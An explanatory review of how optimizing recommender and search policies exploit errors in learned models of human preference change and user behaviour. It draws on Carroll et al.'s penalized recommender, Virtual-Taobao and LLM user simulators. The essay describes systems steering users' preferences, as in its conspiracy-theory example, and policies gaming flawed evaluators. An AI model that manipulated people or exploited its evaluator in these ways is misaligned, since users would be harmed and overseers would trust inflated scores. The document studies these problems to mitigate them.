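# How optimizing agents exploit errors in learned models of human preference change

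## How an objective against changing people's preferences comes to rely on a learned model

AI systems that interact with the same people repeatedly can change what those people want. A news feed that shows a reader mostly football may make the reader more interested in football, and a chatbot may talk its user into or out of a plan. Some researchers would guard against manipulation by penalizing the system during training for the preference changes it causes. The size of those changes is usually estimated by a learned model of how people respond. A system can then score well by leaving people's preferences alone, or by changing them in ways that the model fails to predict. Machine-learning researchers call it model exploitation when a system does well inside a model because of the model's errors but does badly in reality.

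### The parts of the objective

Suppose a company runs a news feed. The feed's *policy* is the rule the software uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Here, it chooses which articles to show next based on those the reader has already seen and clicked on. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes recommenders in general this way. At each step the user picks one item from a list, and the policy uses the whole history of lists and picks to choose the next list. The company keeps these histories as *logged data*, which are records of past interactions gathered while earlier policies were running.

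Most feeds are optimized for engagement, such as clicks and reading time. A company may train its policy by *reinforcement learning* (RL), which uses trial and error to raise the total reward over a sequence of actions. Changing the reader's preferences is then one way to raise the total. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who dislikes them. The first showing scores −100 by his present tastes, but it also turns him into a believer, and every later showing scores 100. Over any run of more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob, even though the objective doesn't mention converting him.

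A *preference-shift penalty* is a term in the training objective that lowers a policy's score for the preference changes a model predicts it will cause. In its simplest form the objective reads:

score = engagement − λ × predicted shift

Here λ is a weight that the company picks. Measuring the shift also requires a *baseline*, the course of preferences that the company compares against. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, whose penalized recommender is the most direct attempt at such an objective, uses two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a shift. The other is the path that preferences would take under a recommender that picks items at random, which approximates having no recommender.

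Neither baseline is obviously right. If change is measured against initial preferences, a reader outgrowing a taste counts as damage. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and each one either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that inaction is the only optimal choice in many settings. A penalty could therefore penalize the wrong changes even if every prediction behind it were correct. A company that has chosen a baseline still has to quantify the shift from it.

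### Why the number comes from a model

Preferences can't be observed directly, so a system that logs clicks has to infer what people want by assuming something about how they choose. Asking people what they want helps less than one might expect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked. For example, they favor a medical treatment more when it is described by its survival rate than by the equivalent mortality rate.

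The company also wants to know what a policy will do to readers before deploying it, but its logs only record what readers did under older policies. A trial on real readers would be informative, but it would expose them to the influence the penalty is meant to prevent. Even then, the trial would show only one of the two outcomes in the subtraction for each reader, because the same reader cannot spend the same year both with the new feed and without it. A randomized experiment can compare only groups of readers.

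The company fits a *preference-dynamics model*, which predicts how a person's preferences change in response to what a system does. In the method of Carroll and colleagues, a neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences, and an assumed choice rule converts those preferences into a predicted click. Training adjusts the network until its predicted clicks match the logged ones. It never compares the predicted preferences with the user's actual preferences, which the logs don't record.

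To predict further ahead, the software draws a simulated click, adds it to the history as if it had happened, and predicts again. The model now serves as a *user simulator*, producing choices in place of real people, and the company can train a policy against it for as long as it likes. But a new policy produces histories unlike any in the logs. The 2022 paper acknowledges this problem and suggests that logs produced by many diverse policies might help.

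### Three feeds

Suppose the company compares three feeds, A, B and C, with λ set to 1. The model correctly predicts engagement for all three and the preference shift for A and B. Feed C actually shifts preferences by 6, but the model predicts 1, perhaps because C relies on a kind of article that earlier feeds rarely showed.

| Feed | Engagement | True shift | Predicted shift | True score, λ = 1 | Predicted score, λ = 1 | True score, λ = 3 | Predicted score, λ = 3 |
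|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | −10 | 5 |

Feed A has the highest true score and C the lowest. But C has the highest predicted score, 7, so the company deploys it. If someone then triples the penalty because it seems too weak, C still has the highest predicted score, now 5, while its true score drops from 2 to −10.

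No other weight would have put A first, because the model assigns A and C the same shift. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both, so C keeps its lead of 3 whatever λ is. With correct predictions, any weight above two-thirds would have put A first. A policy's *overestimate* is the score it gets from the learned model minus the score it would get from real people. For feed C, the overestimate is 5 at the lower weight and 15 at the higher one. A heavier penalty increases the overestimate for any policy whose shift the model underestimates.

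*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true order is the reverse, as happens here with C and A. The definition depends only on order, so a model can get every shift wrong and do no harm. If the company's model underestimated every shift by 1, the three feeds would score 5, 4 and 3 at λ = 1. Each score would be one point too high, but A would still rank first.

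Harmless errors of that sort are hard to guarantee. The paper proves that over the set of all policies, including those whose behavior varies with time, any model that doesn't rank them exactly as reality does must reverse the order of at least one pair, leaving aside cases where all policies score the same. The reversal may do little harm, because the pair could be far down the ranking, where no search for the best policy would end up, or the two policies could differ only slightly in true value. How much harm to expect depends on how training picks among policies.

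### How a search finds the errors

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 wording, which says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In the feed example, the regularity is the match between predicted and true shifts in the logs, and the pressure is the search for a policy with a high predicted score.

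One part of the effect needs no flaw in the model beyond ordinary noise. Suppose that several feeds are equally good, and that the model's score for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Every single estimate is unbiased. But the company picks the feed with the highest estimate, and since the feeds do not really differ, that is simply the feed with the most flattering error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the resulting disappointment. For three options the winner's expected overestimate is 0.85s. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a statistics article on extreme values in normal samples, gives larger figures for larger searches:

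- about 1.5s for 10 options
- about 3.2s for 1,000 options
- about 4.9s for a million options

If s is one point on the scale used for the three feeds, a search through 1,000 equally good candidates returns one that looks about 3.2 points better than it is. That is more than the gap between the best and worst feeds in the table at λ = 1.

The overestimate is smaller when the options truly differ in value, because noise is then less likely to make a worse option look best. For three options, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an expected overestimate of 0.54s when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21s when they are two apart. (The figures first published, 0.22 and 0.05, were too low.) The overestimate also grows slowly as the number of options increases. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, a company could estimate the overestimate and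 subtract it.

The errors of a preference-dynamics model are unlikely to follow a normal distribution, and very large errors may be more common than that distribution allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error distribution determines whether Goodhart's law takes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, or a strong form, in which it does harm.

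Errors can also be systematic, in which case more data may not remove them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs a case with a single dial that runs from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line until the dial reaches 0.99, then falls steeply to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over the dial, fits a straight line through the origin. The fit is very good, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum outcome. But the fitted line keeps rising all the way to 1, so the optimizer turns the dial to 1, where the line predicts 99.5% of the maximum and the true outcome is zero. A second model fitted to fresh data would be the same line, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

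They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, in an environment built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which evaluates a policy with a predictive model, produced an estimate of around 60% for employment gains. A company that scores its feeds with a preference-dynamics model evaluates policies in the same way, although none of this work concerns preferences.

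Bastani and colleagues write the overestimate as the model's average error over the actions the chosen policy takes, whereas an ordinary accuracy test averages the error over the actions in the logs. The gap between these two averages distinguishes a model that is simply inaccurate from one whose errors the policy exploits. Suppose one logged session in a hundred resembled feed C. The model's predicted shifts would then be off by 0.05 on average, an excellent result on held-out logs. Once the company deploys C, every session resembles C, and the same model is off by 5 on average.

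Training makes small changes to a policy, computes the score, and keeps the changes that raise it. A gain counts the same whether it comes from pleasing readers or from a shift the model missed, so the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors without any intention to deceive. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the danger can come from the optimizer itself as well as from outside adversaries.

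Long horizons make the model's errors worse. Preferences change over weeks or months, so the model has to predict many steps ahead, using each prediction as an input to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, shows that the accumulated error can grow exponentially with the number of steps when the learned dynamics amplify differences. For example, if each step adds one unit of new error and increases the inherited error by a fifth, the total is about 26 units after ten steps and about 187 after twenty. If each step instead reduces the inherited error by a fifth, as might happen when tastes tend to return to where they were, the total never exceeds 5 units.

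Accuracy at predicting the next click is a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for this purpose. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks in learned models of environments, cites work showing that a model can predict one step accurately and still give poor results when a system acts on it. The survey adds that local errors distort later predictions most once the simulated events move outside the training data.

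### Four routes to an overestimate

The same thing can happen without a penalty on preference change. A policy trained against a model of what users click, buy or say gains from errors in the predicted behavior, just as feed C gains from an error in the predicted shift. In either case, an overestimate can arise in four ways.

- By *extrapolation*, which is prediction for situations unlike those in the data the model was fitted to, a policy steers people into states that the model predicts badly.
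- Through omitted channels, a policy changes people by an *influence channel* that the model leaves out, a causal route such as their beliefs, their friends or their decision to keep using the service.
- Through shaped data, a policy affects the records that the company later uses for *retraining*, which means refitting the model on newer data, so that the policy's own influence comes to look like ordinary behavior.
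- With a stale model, a policy acts on a population that has changed since the company fitted the model, sometimes because deployment itself changed it, as in *performative prediction*, where deploying a model alters the population it predicts.

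## A recommender penalized for predicted preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained a recommender with a penalty for preference shifts, computed using a learned model of preference dynamics. They used simulated people, whose true preferences are known, so they could compare the score the model predicted for each policy with the score the policy earned. For one policy, the predicted score was more than twice the true one, but the penalty still worked.

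### From logged choices to a penalty

The model is a tiny two-layer transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots. It uses the assumed choice rule to infer a user's preferences from the items they chose and the slates they chose from (a slate is the list of items on offer at one step). It then serves as the user simulator.

The preference estimates depend heavily on the choice rule. Carroll and colleagues argue that inferring preferences would be too hard without some such assumption, and note that earlier work on preference shifts assumed even more by specifying the whole process by which preferences change. Even with the rule fixed, different beliefs about someone's preferences can imply exactly the same clicks. The network still recovered good estimates in the experiment, which Carroll and colleagues credit to the form of its output, a mixture of bell curves that happened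 to suit the simulated users.

The penalty also needs two baselines, which the paper calls "safe shifts" because they are assumed not to be especially harmful. One is no change from the initial preferences. The other is natural preference shifts, defined as the changes that would occur under a random recommender. Ideally, "natural" would describe how tastes develop in someone who knows all the content there is and chooses freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the paper uses random slates instead, because at least no policy is steering the user.

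The logs don't contain either baseline, so two networks estimate them. The first infers a user's initial preferences from their record. The second uses that estimate to predict how those preferences would have developed if the user had seen random slates from the first day. Starting the prediction from current preferences would miss part of the damage, because earlier recommenders may already have pushed users to extremes.

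The penalty then compares how the items people pick would rate under different preferences. Let E be the engagement those items produce given the user's current preferences. Let I be the engagement the same items would produce given the initial preferences, and N the engagement they would produce given the preferences of someone with a random feed. The distance from the initial preferences is E − I, and the distance from the natural course is E − N. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement gives

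E − ⅓(E − I) − ⅓(E − N) = ⅓(E + I + N)

In effect, the penalized recommender maximizes E + I + N, with equal weight on each term in the experiment. A policy scores well for recommending items that people like now, would have liked at the start, and would like after a random feed.

As defined, these "distances" can be negative when people pick items that their earlier selves would have enjoyed more than they do. The penalty covers only the items people pick. If a feed full of football ended a reader's interest in opera, neither distance would reflect the loss, because both compare only the value of football.

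### The simulated users

Preferences and items are directions on a circle. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, ranging from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite direction. All users' preferences start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. Users choose items by the conditional logit, a standard rule in economics under which the chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate and grows exponentially with the engagement it would give.

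Carroll and colleagues modeled how users' preferences change by adapting Bernheim and colleagues' economic theory of chosen preferences. After each slate, a user forms an expectation about future slates that exaggerates whatever was most common in the last one. The user then tends to move toward preferences that the expected slates would satisfy, such as a liking for football if they expect only football.

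Carroll and colleagues also gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate users. Users choose more consistently when their preferences lie at some points on the circle than at others, and more consistent users produce more engagement. The consistency parameter has a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Under random slates, preferences drift from 130° toward the nearer, lower peak, but a policy trained only on engagement drives them to the higher one.

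The logged data consist of 10,000 ten-step sessions, with 7,500 used to fit the model and 2,500 to test it. Half the sessions came from a policy that picked at random among 72 slates, each concentrated on one part of the circle. In the other half, users saw an even mix of all content 80% of the time and one of the 72 slates otherwise. On the test sessions, the model predicted preferences about as well as an exact calculation based on a full description of how the simulated users work.

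The new recommenders had only six slates to choose from, and each score is an average over 1,000 simulated sessions. Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored policies on the true simulated users, to test the objective separately from the model. On E + I + N, the unpenalized RL policy scored 6.33, a myopic policy, which maximizes only the next step's engagement, scored 9.69, and the penalized RL policy scored 16.05. Engagement was about 30% lower with the penalty, at 5.28 compared with 7.49 under unpenalized RL. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might not accept it.

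### Predicted and true scores

In practice a company would have to train its policies in the learned simulator and score them with the learned model. The table gives each RL policy's score under the learned model, followed by its true score.

| RL policy | E, predicted / true | I, predicted / true | N, predicted / true | Total, predicted / true | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained in the simulator | 6.49 / 6.40 | −0.80 / −1.24 | 1.48 / −1.83 | 7.17 / 3.36 | 3.81 |
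| Penalized, trained in the simulator | 5.78 / 5.48 | 4.94 / 5.61 | 4.41 / 4.43 | 15.15 / 15.52 | −0.37 |
| Unpenalized, trained on true users | 5.58 / 7.49 | 1.28 / −0.08 | 2.05 / −1.09 | 8.91 / 6.33 | 2.58 |
| Penalized, trained on true users | 5.42 / 5.28 | 5.57 / 6.21 | 3.88 / 4.57 | 14.87 / 16.05 | −1.18 |

The unpenalized policy from the simulator has the largest overestimate, 3.81, of which 3.31 comes from N, the random-feed term. By the model's estimate, people with a random feed would have mildly liked the items this policy got users to pick, when in fact they would have disliked them. A company that used the model only to audit this policy would have underestimated its distance from the natural course, E − N, by about two-fifths (5.01 instead of 8.23).

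This overestimate does not show a policy exploiting the penalty. The policy was trained on engagement alone, which the model overestimates by only 0.09, so errors in I and N could not have affected its training. The unpenalized policy trained on the true users supports this reading, because the model overestimates its N term by 3.14 even though the policy was not trained on the model. Both policies moved people far from where they began, and the model overestimated these policies most. The error is one of extrapolation, which a search could exploit if doing so raised its objective.

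The penalized policy trained in the simulator could have exploited the simulator's errors, because its training rewarded predicted I and N. But its true score was 15.52, slightly higher than the predicted 15.15. Training on the true users would have raised the score by only another 0.53, or about 3%. In this environment, a penalty computed with an imperfect model therefore removed nearly all of the shift that a penalty computed from the true users would have removed.

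Carroll and colleagues also report that the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as true users do. This holds for the comparison they make, in which the penalized policy beats the unpenalized one under either way of training. Across all four policies, however, the top two change places. The penalized policy trained in the simulator scores higher there than the one trained on true users (15.15 to 14.87), but with true users it scores lower (15.52 to 16.05). A mild selection effect would produce this swap, since training in the simulator favors whatever the simulator overrates. The standard errors, all below 0.1, cover variation between simulated sessions but not between training runs, so a repeat might not reproduce the swap.

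### A baseline that is itself a prediction

For the unpenalized policy from the simulator, the model estimated engagement almost exactly but got the random-feed term badly wrong. The penalty can therefore fail even if the model accurately predicts what people do under the new policy, because it also depends on what they would have wanted without that policy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that checking predicted behavior against real behavior can give confidence in the model. Their figures show a limit to this check, since behavior under the new policy doesn't show what people would have preferred after a random feed.

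The baseline had looked sound in a separate test on 1,000 simulated users with no history, where the predicted course of preferences under random slates resembled the true one. Penalized training requires a harder prediction, the baseline for a particular user whose history comes from the policy being trained. The network that makes this prediction did somewhat worse than the others on held-out data. The paper gives two likely reasons: the network relies on an approximate estimate of the user's starting point, and it has to predict the effects of a different policy from the one that generated the data.

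The paper doesn't explain the large error in N, but the two peaks suggest a possible cause. A user who starts at 130° tends to drift toward 80° under a random feed, while one who starts much further round the circle would drift toward 270°. If the network places a user's starting point too close to the line dividing these two outcomes, it may give too much probability to the wrong one. Items near 270° would then look like things the user would have come to like anyway. In this way, a modest error about the start (the I term is off by 0.44) could become a large error about the baseline.

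### Why the penalty held

The model ranked the two policies correctly partly because the gap between them was large. The penalized policy from the simulator truly beat the unpenalized one by 12.16 points, and the model's errors reduced the predicted lead to 7.98. The weight on the penalty hardly mattered either. If I and N each get a weight w, the two policies' true scores cross at a w of about 0.07 and their predicted scores at about 0.08, so the model ranks them correctly at any weight outside that narrow range, including the weight of 1 used in the experiment.

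The penalty may also have kept the policy in states where the model was accurate. The logs contain many users who started near 130° and saw a nearly random feed. A policy that scores well on I and N keeps people near those preferences, so it is less likely to reach states the model predicts badly. This explanation and the following points about the setup are inferences, because the paper doesn't vary these features one at a time.

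- **Six slates.** All six also occur in the logs, so the policy could surprise the model only through the order in which it showed them. Ten steps allow about 60 million orders, but a real feed chooses among far more items and can show combinations that no earlier feed has shown.
- **Ten steps.** Compounding errors have little room to grow in so short a session, and slow forms of influence have no time to pay off.
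- **Varied logs.** Half the sessions came from random choices among many slates, and most of the rest resembled the random baseline. A company whose past feeds all chased engagement would have much less data on either.
- **A correct choice rule.** In the policy experiments, the assumed rule was the one the users really followed. Carroll and colleagues tried a wrong rule too and found that moderate errors did limited damage to the model's predictions, but they report no policy trained with it.

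The search was also weak by current standards, with each training run taking under half an hour on a laptop. A stronger optimizer with more actions would have more opportunities to find a policy whose predicted I and N are both wrong in its favor, but the 2022 result doesn't show how often it would succeed.

Only expectations about future content drove the simulated users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on other beliefs too, such as beliefs about the world, and say that capturing these effects might take much more data and more diverse data. They also acknowledge that they designed the environment so that RL would act on its incentive to manipulate users, which not every real setting would allow.

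### Later work on the objective

Later research has mostly taken the preference dynamics as given and studied what such a recommender should aim for. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides models of preference change into those borrowed from psychology and opinion dynamics and those learned from data. The 2022 recommender uses a learned model. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) instead specifies how preferences change. Its recommender never suggests harmful items, but users can still find them elsewhere. The best recommendations differ drastically when the analysis allows for changing preferences.

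The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues presents a general mathematical model of preference change, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a sequence of decisions with states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. The same event may be good by one reward function and bad by another, and the formalism does not specify which should count.

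The 2022 objective adds together E, I and N, three of the eight objectives that the 2024 paper compares. To evaluate each step, E uses the person's preferences at that moment, I uses their initial preferences, and N uses the preferences they would have had without the system. The 2024 paper finds that all three have faults even when every prediction is correct.

One of its examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He doesn't pursue it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. The best policy under his baseline preferences, which he has now and would keep without the assistant, is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this moves his preferences away from the baseline. The same can happen with I and N in the 2022 objective, because they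 reward outcomes that the baseline preferences favor, whether or not the person's preferences stay near the baseline.

Optimizing for initial preferences can also lock people into them. If Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, already believes the theories when training begins, the best policy by his initial preferences is to keep him believing. If he lost interest by chance, the policy would draw him back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this kind of lock-in across a population. In their simulation, each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls the user toward it. Under their update rule, an estimate that closes a tenth of the gap at each step settles ten steps behind a user whose values drift steadily. A baseline of initial preferences corresponds to an estimate that never updates,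 so it falls further behind as the person keeps changing.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues also proves a result relevant to the ten-step sessions of 2022, for a simple setting with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the change raises the long-run average reward, as judged by the person's preferences at each moment, then influencing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. Short horizons don't solve the problem in general, because they can leave out delayed harms. For example, clickbait attracts attention immediately but erodes trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it.

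A stricter alternative to a penalty is to require that preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, this makes inaction the only optimal policy. Another proposal in the paper permits influence if the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function. Kanwal and Tran object that this, too, would often recommend inaction. The 2024 paper notes that the preference dynamics would have to be learned in practice but assumes they are known, so it doesn't test what happens when an optimizer uses a flawed model of them.

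Kanwal and Tran propose a cap instead. The distance between a person's expected preferences under the policy and under a baseline policy must stay below a limit at every step, and the sum of these distances must stay below a second limit. The baseline can depend on the setting, so for an educational system it might be a human tutor. Because the cap compares averages, it could register little or no distance for a policy that might push someone to either of two opposite extremes. The cap can also fail when the model mispredicts preferences. In the earlier example of three feeds, a cap of 2 on the predicted shift would exclude feed B, whose shift the model correctly predicts to be 4, but allow feed C, which has a predicted shift of 1 and a true shift of 6. The recommender would then choose C because it has the highest engagement of the feeds still allowed.

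## A shopping search engine trained on simulated customers at Taobao

Carroll and colleagues could test their recommender only on simulated people. Four years earlier, *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) described a search engine for Taobao, one of the largest online shopping sites. Researchers at Nanjing University and the Chinese retailer Alibaba trained its policy in a learned simulator and then ran it on real shoppers. Their model predicts purchases, and their objective has no penalty on preference change, but the same mechanism appeared when a strong RL algorithm exploited the model's errors and produced a policy that did badly on the real site.

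### The simulated site

When a customer searches on Taobao, the engine returns a ranked page of goods, and the customer buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The engine's action is a vector, or list of numbers. In the version of the simulator that the team later released, the vector has 27 numbers, each a weight on one attribute of the goods, such as price or past sales. The engine multiplies each item's attributes by these weights, adds up the results and shows the ten items with the highest totals. It earns a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

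RL needs many trials, and trials on real shoppers cost money and can annoy them, so Shi and colleagues built a simulator to train in. For data, they used part of the real site to run an engine that chose its vectors at random, and they kept about 400 million records.

The first learned part generates imaginary customers. One neural network turns random numbers into a customer with a search request, a second learns to distinguish these customers from real ones, and the first learns to produce customers that the second classifies as real. The standard version of this method kept producing the most common kinds of customer, so Shi and colleagues added two terms to the training objective, one that rewards variety and another that penalizes departures from the real mix of customer types. In a sample of a million generated customers, the mix of search categories and purchasing power came close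 to the real one.

The second part predicts what a customer does, given the customer's features, the engine's vector and the page number. Shi and colleagues trained this customer model jointly with a model of the engine. The two models generate simulated sessions together, and a third network, which learns to distinguish these from real sessions, supplies the training signal. A simpler method is behavior cloning, which copies the logged response to each logged situation, but the logs come from one engine policy and the simulator is meant for trying others. Joint training exposes the customer model to a changing range of engine behavior, which should help it generalize to new policies. Its only data on real customers still comes from the logged sessions, so it must extrapolate to vectors unlike those the random engine used.

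The simulator passed the team's early tests. In one, the team divided a day's records into twelve periods, trained a simulator on each, and found that the simulated purchase rate followed the real one through the day. These tests used the random engine that had produced the records, so they couldn't show how the simulator would perform with a new engine.

### A policy that fit the simulator too well

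Shi and colleagues found that the simulator was most accurate for policies similar to the historical one, but such policies offer little improvement. When they trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a strong RL algorithm, the policy could easily score well in the simulator and do poorly on the real site, a failure they call overfitting to the simulator. TRPO limits how much a policy changes in each training step, but many small steps can still take it far from the logged data. They don't report the simulated and live scores side by side, so the size of the overestimate is unknown.

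The failure didn't depend on errors growing over a long series of predictions. In this model, a customer's features stay the same when they turn the page, and the next request comes from a newly generated customer, whatever the engine did before.

The team's remedy was to discourage actions unlike those in the logs. They couldn't measure the distance from the historical policy directly, because in practice that policy is often unavailable. They noticed, however, that most historical vectors were short, and so they reduced the reward for long ones. They call this the action norm constraint:

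r′ = r / (1 + ρ max(|a| − μ, 0))

Here r is the original reward, r′ is the reward used in training, and a is the engine's vector. The vector's norm, or length, is |a|, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The reduction begins when this length reaches the threshold μ, and ρ controls how steeply the reward falls beyond it. Shi and colleagues used ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01.

Suppose the engine gives two attributes weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and all others zero. The vector's length is 0.5, which exceeds the threshold by 0.49, so the reward for a simulated purchase is 1/1.49, or about 0.67. The engine would do better with a vector below the threshold unless this one's predicted chance of purchase is at least 1.49 times as high, such as 15% instead of 10%. The constraint therefore keeps the engine from gaining by small overestimates of that chance, but it could still gain from a large enough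 one.

Length is a reasonable stand-in for distance from the data if the logged vectors cluster around zero and point in all directions, because a long vector then resembles nothing in the logs. Judging by the released version, the constraint may also help for a reason Shi and colleagues don't discuss. Doubling every weight leaves the order of the goods unchanged, so a real shopper would see the same page. But the simulated customer responds to the vector itself and might become more likely to buy. If the live engine ranked goods the same way, a policy could have gained simulated sales just by lengthening its vectors.

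Vector length is a poor stand-in for distance from the logged data when the logged vectors cluster away from zero. Suppose an older engine with only two weights always chose values near (3, 0). The vector (0, 3) has the same length as (3, 0), so the constraint treats them alike, although the logs contain nothing like (0, 3). The vector (0, 0) gets no reduction in reward, even though it is 3 units from the data. Length also doesn't account for who is searching. A short vector that the engine often used for people buying phones may be new for people buying medicine.

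Later methods penalize the model's uncertainty instead. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) changes the model itself, using a contest in which one side trains a policy to exploit the current model as much as possible and the other looks for a model that withstands such a policy.

### Results with real shoppers

On the live site, the constrained policy consistently outperformed the unconstrained one in both the value and the number of goods sold. Shi and colleagues then compared the constrained policy with two policies trained on the logs by supervised learning. The first imitated the engine's actions in records that ended in a purchase. The second also learned to avoid actions from records without a purchase, and had its own small penalty on action size.

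With the policy trained in the simulator, 10.1% of page views included a purchase, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% with the supervised policies, which are relative gains of about 5% and 3%. The team could run only two policies at a time, so it tested the baselines separately. It reports no margins of error for the three rates and no comparison with the engine that Taobao normally used. Even so, the experiment shows that a policy trained in a flawed simulator can work on real people, provided something keeps the optimization close to the data.

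Shi and colleagues also tested how long a policy stays useful. They trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's records and ran it in simulators built from data a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over a random policy shrank with time. When they built the training simulator with behavior cloning instead, the advantage shrank faster, and after a month the policy did worse than random. The test involved no real shoppers. The team apparently used behavior cloning for the later simulators too, so the decline could reflect disagreement between simulators as well as changes in the customers.

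The simulator has no variable for a change in taste, so it couldn't be used to calculate a preference-shift penalty. But a policy penalized for predicted preference shifts could exploit errors in the model that predicts them in the same way. Those errors would be harder to catch, because sales records show purchases but not preference shifts.

The remedy carries over less well, because keeping a policy close to past behavior makes its effects easier to predict but doesn't make them small. If the old engine was already changing what people wanted, a policy close to it would probably keep doing so.

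### Language-model customers

Simulating users has since become more common in research on recommenders that use language-model agents. In their survey of this research, *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) found that agents simulated users in 13.3% of papers in 2024 and 24.7% in 2025. They list the calibration of these simulators among the field's unresolved issues.

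Most checks against real people test simulators used to compare or tune recommenders. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) used simulated users to adjust a recommender's settings and report that engagement among real users improved. *AlignUSER* (2026) compares simulated engagement with the results of 55 past A/B tests, in which different groups of users saw different versions of a food platform. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) also uses the outcomes of 55 real tests. It states that further work is especially important for using simulators to optimize adaptive policies that influence users over time.

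*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a real effect a simulator reproduces. The team, which includes Alibaba researchers, took two ranking policies that a large Asian shopping platform had already compared in an A/B test. They ran both on 10,000 simulated users and divided the simulated difference in click rate by the real one. The table shows this ratio beside each simulator's score for predicting the type of a shopper's next action. A perfect simulator would score 1 on both.

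| Simulator | Next-action score | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|---|
| OPTD, the team's own | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| STA | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| AlignUSER | 0.33 | 0.02 |

All five simulators use the same small language model, so the AlignUSER row doesn't show how well the method works with a larger one. The top two predict the next action about equally well, yet one reproduces 71% of the effect and the other 19%. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, overstated the effect, with ratios of 1.58 and 2.15.

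Every simulator at least ranked the two policies in the right order, but one pair is little evidence of how a simulator would rank other policies, and no one had trained either policy to score well in these simulators.

Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, came closer to Taobao's experiment by using a simulator to choose a policy. They fitted a model to logs of new YouTube Music users picking artists they like from a list. The model was a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences step by step, rather than a language model. They tried nine settings of one parameter on simulated users and then ran three of them in a large live experiment. The best setting in the simulator had a predicted gain of 2.35% in artists selected and a live gain of 0.79%. For the other two, the predictions were 0.84% and 0.07%, and the live results were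 0.75% and −0.12%.

The simulator ranked the three settings correctly but overestimated the best one by far the most, as expected from the optimizer's curse. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could also explain this larger overestimate. Hsu and colleagues attribute the simulator's success to varied training data and to new policies that didn't differ radically from the deployed ones. Shi and colleagues had found the same limit when they trained a policy that differed radically.

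A search over nine settings is a much weaker form of optimization than RL. Recent studies that train recommenders on simulated feedback offer less evidence from real people. *Mirroring Users* (2025) adds simulated reactions to a recommender's training data and measures the gains on existing film and game datasets. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) trains a policy on preferences generated by a language model and tests it in three simulated environments. The paper warns that these preferences may differ from what real users do. In *SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same language model can serve as both the simulated user and the recommender, in which case both may make the same errors about people.

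*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from ByteDance and two universities, is the fullest example of RL inside such a simulator. The simulator is a language model trained on about 435,000 histories from a short-video platform. It predicts whether a user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on an item, and can also predict ratings. A smaller model proposes eight items for the same user at the same moment, the simulator scores each, and RL makes the higher-scoring proposals more likely. Logs can't provide this comparison because they only record the user's reaction to the item they saw.

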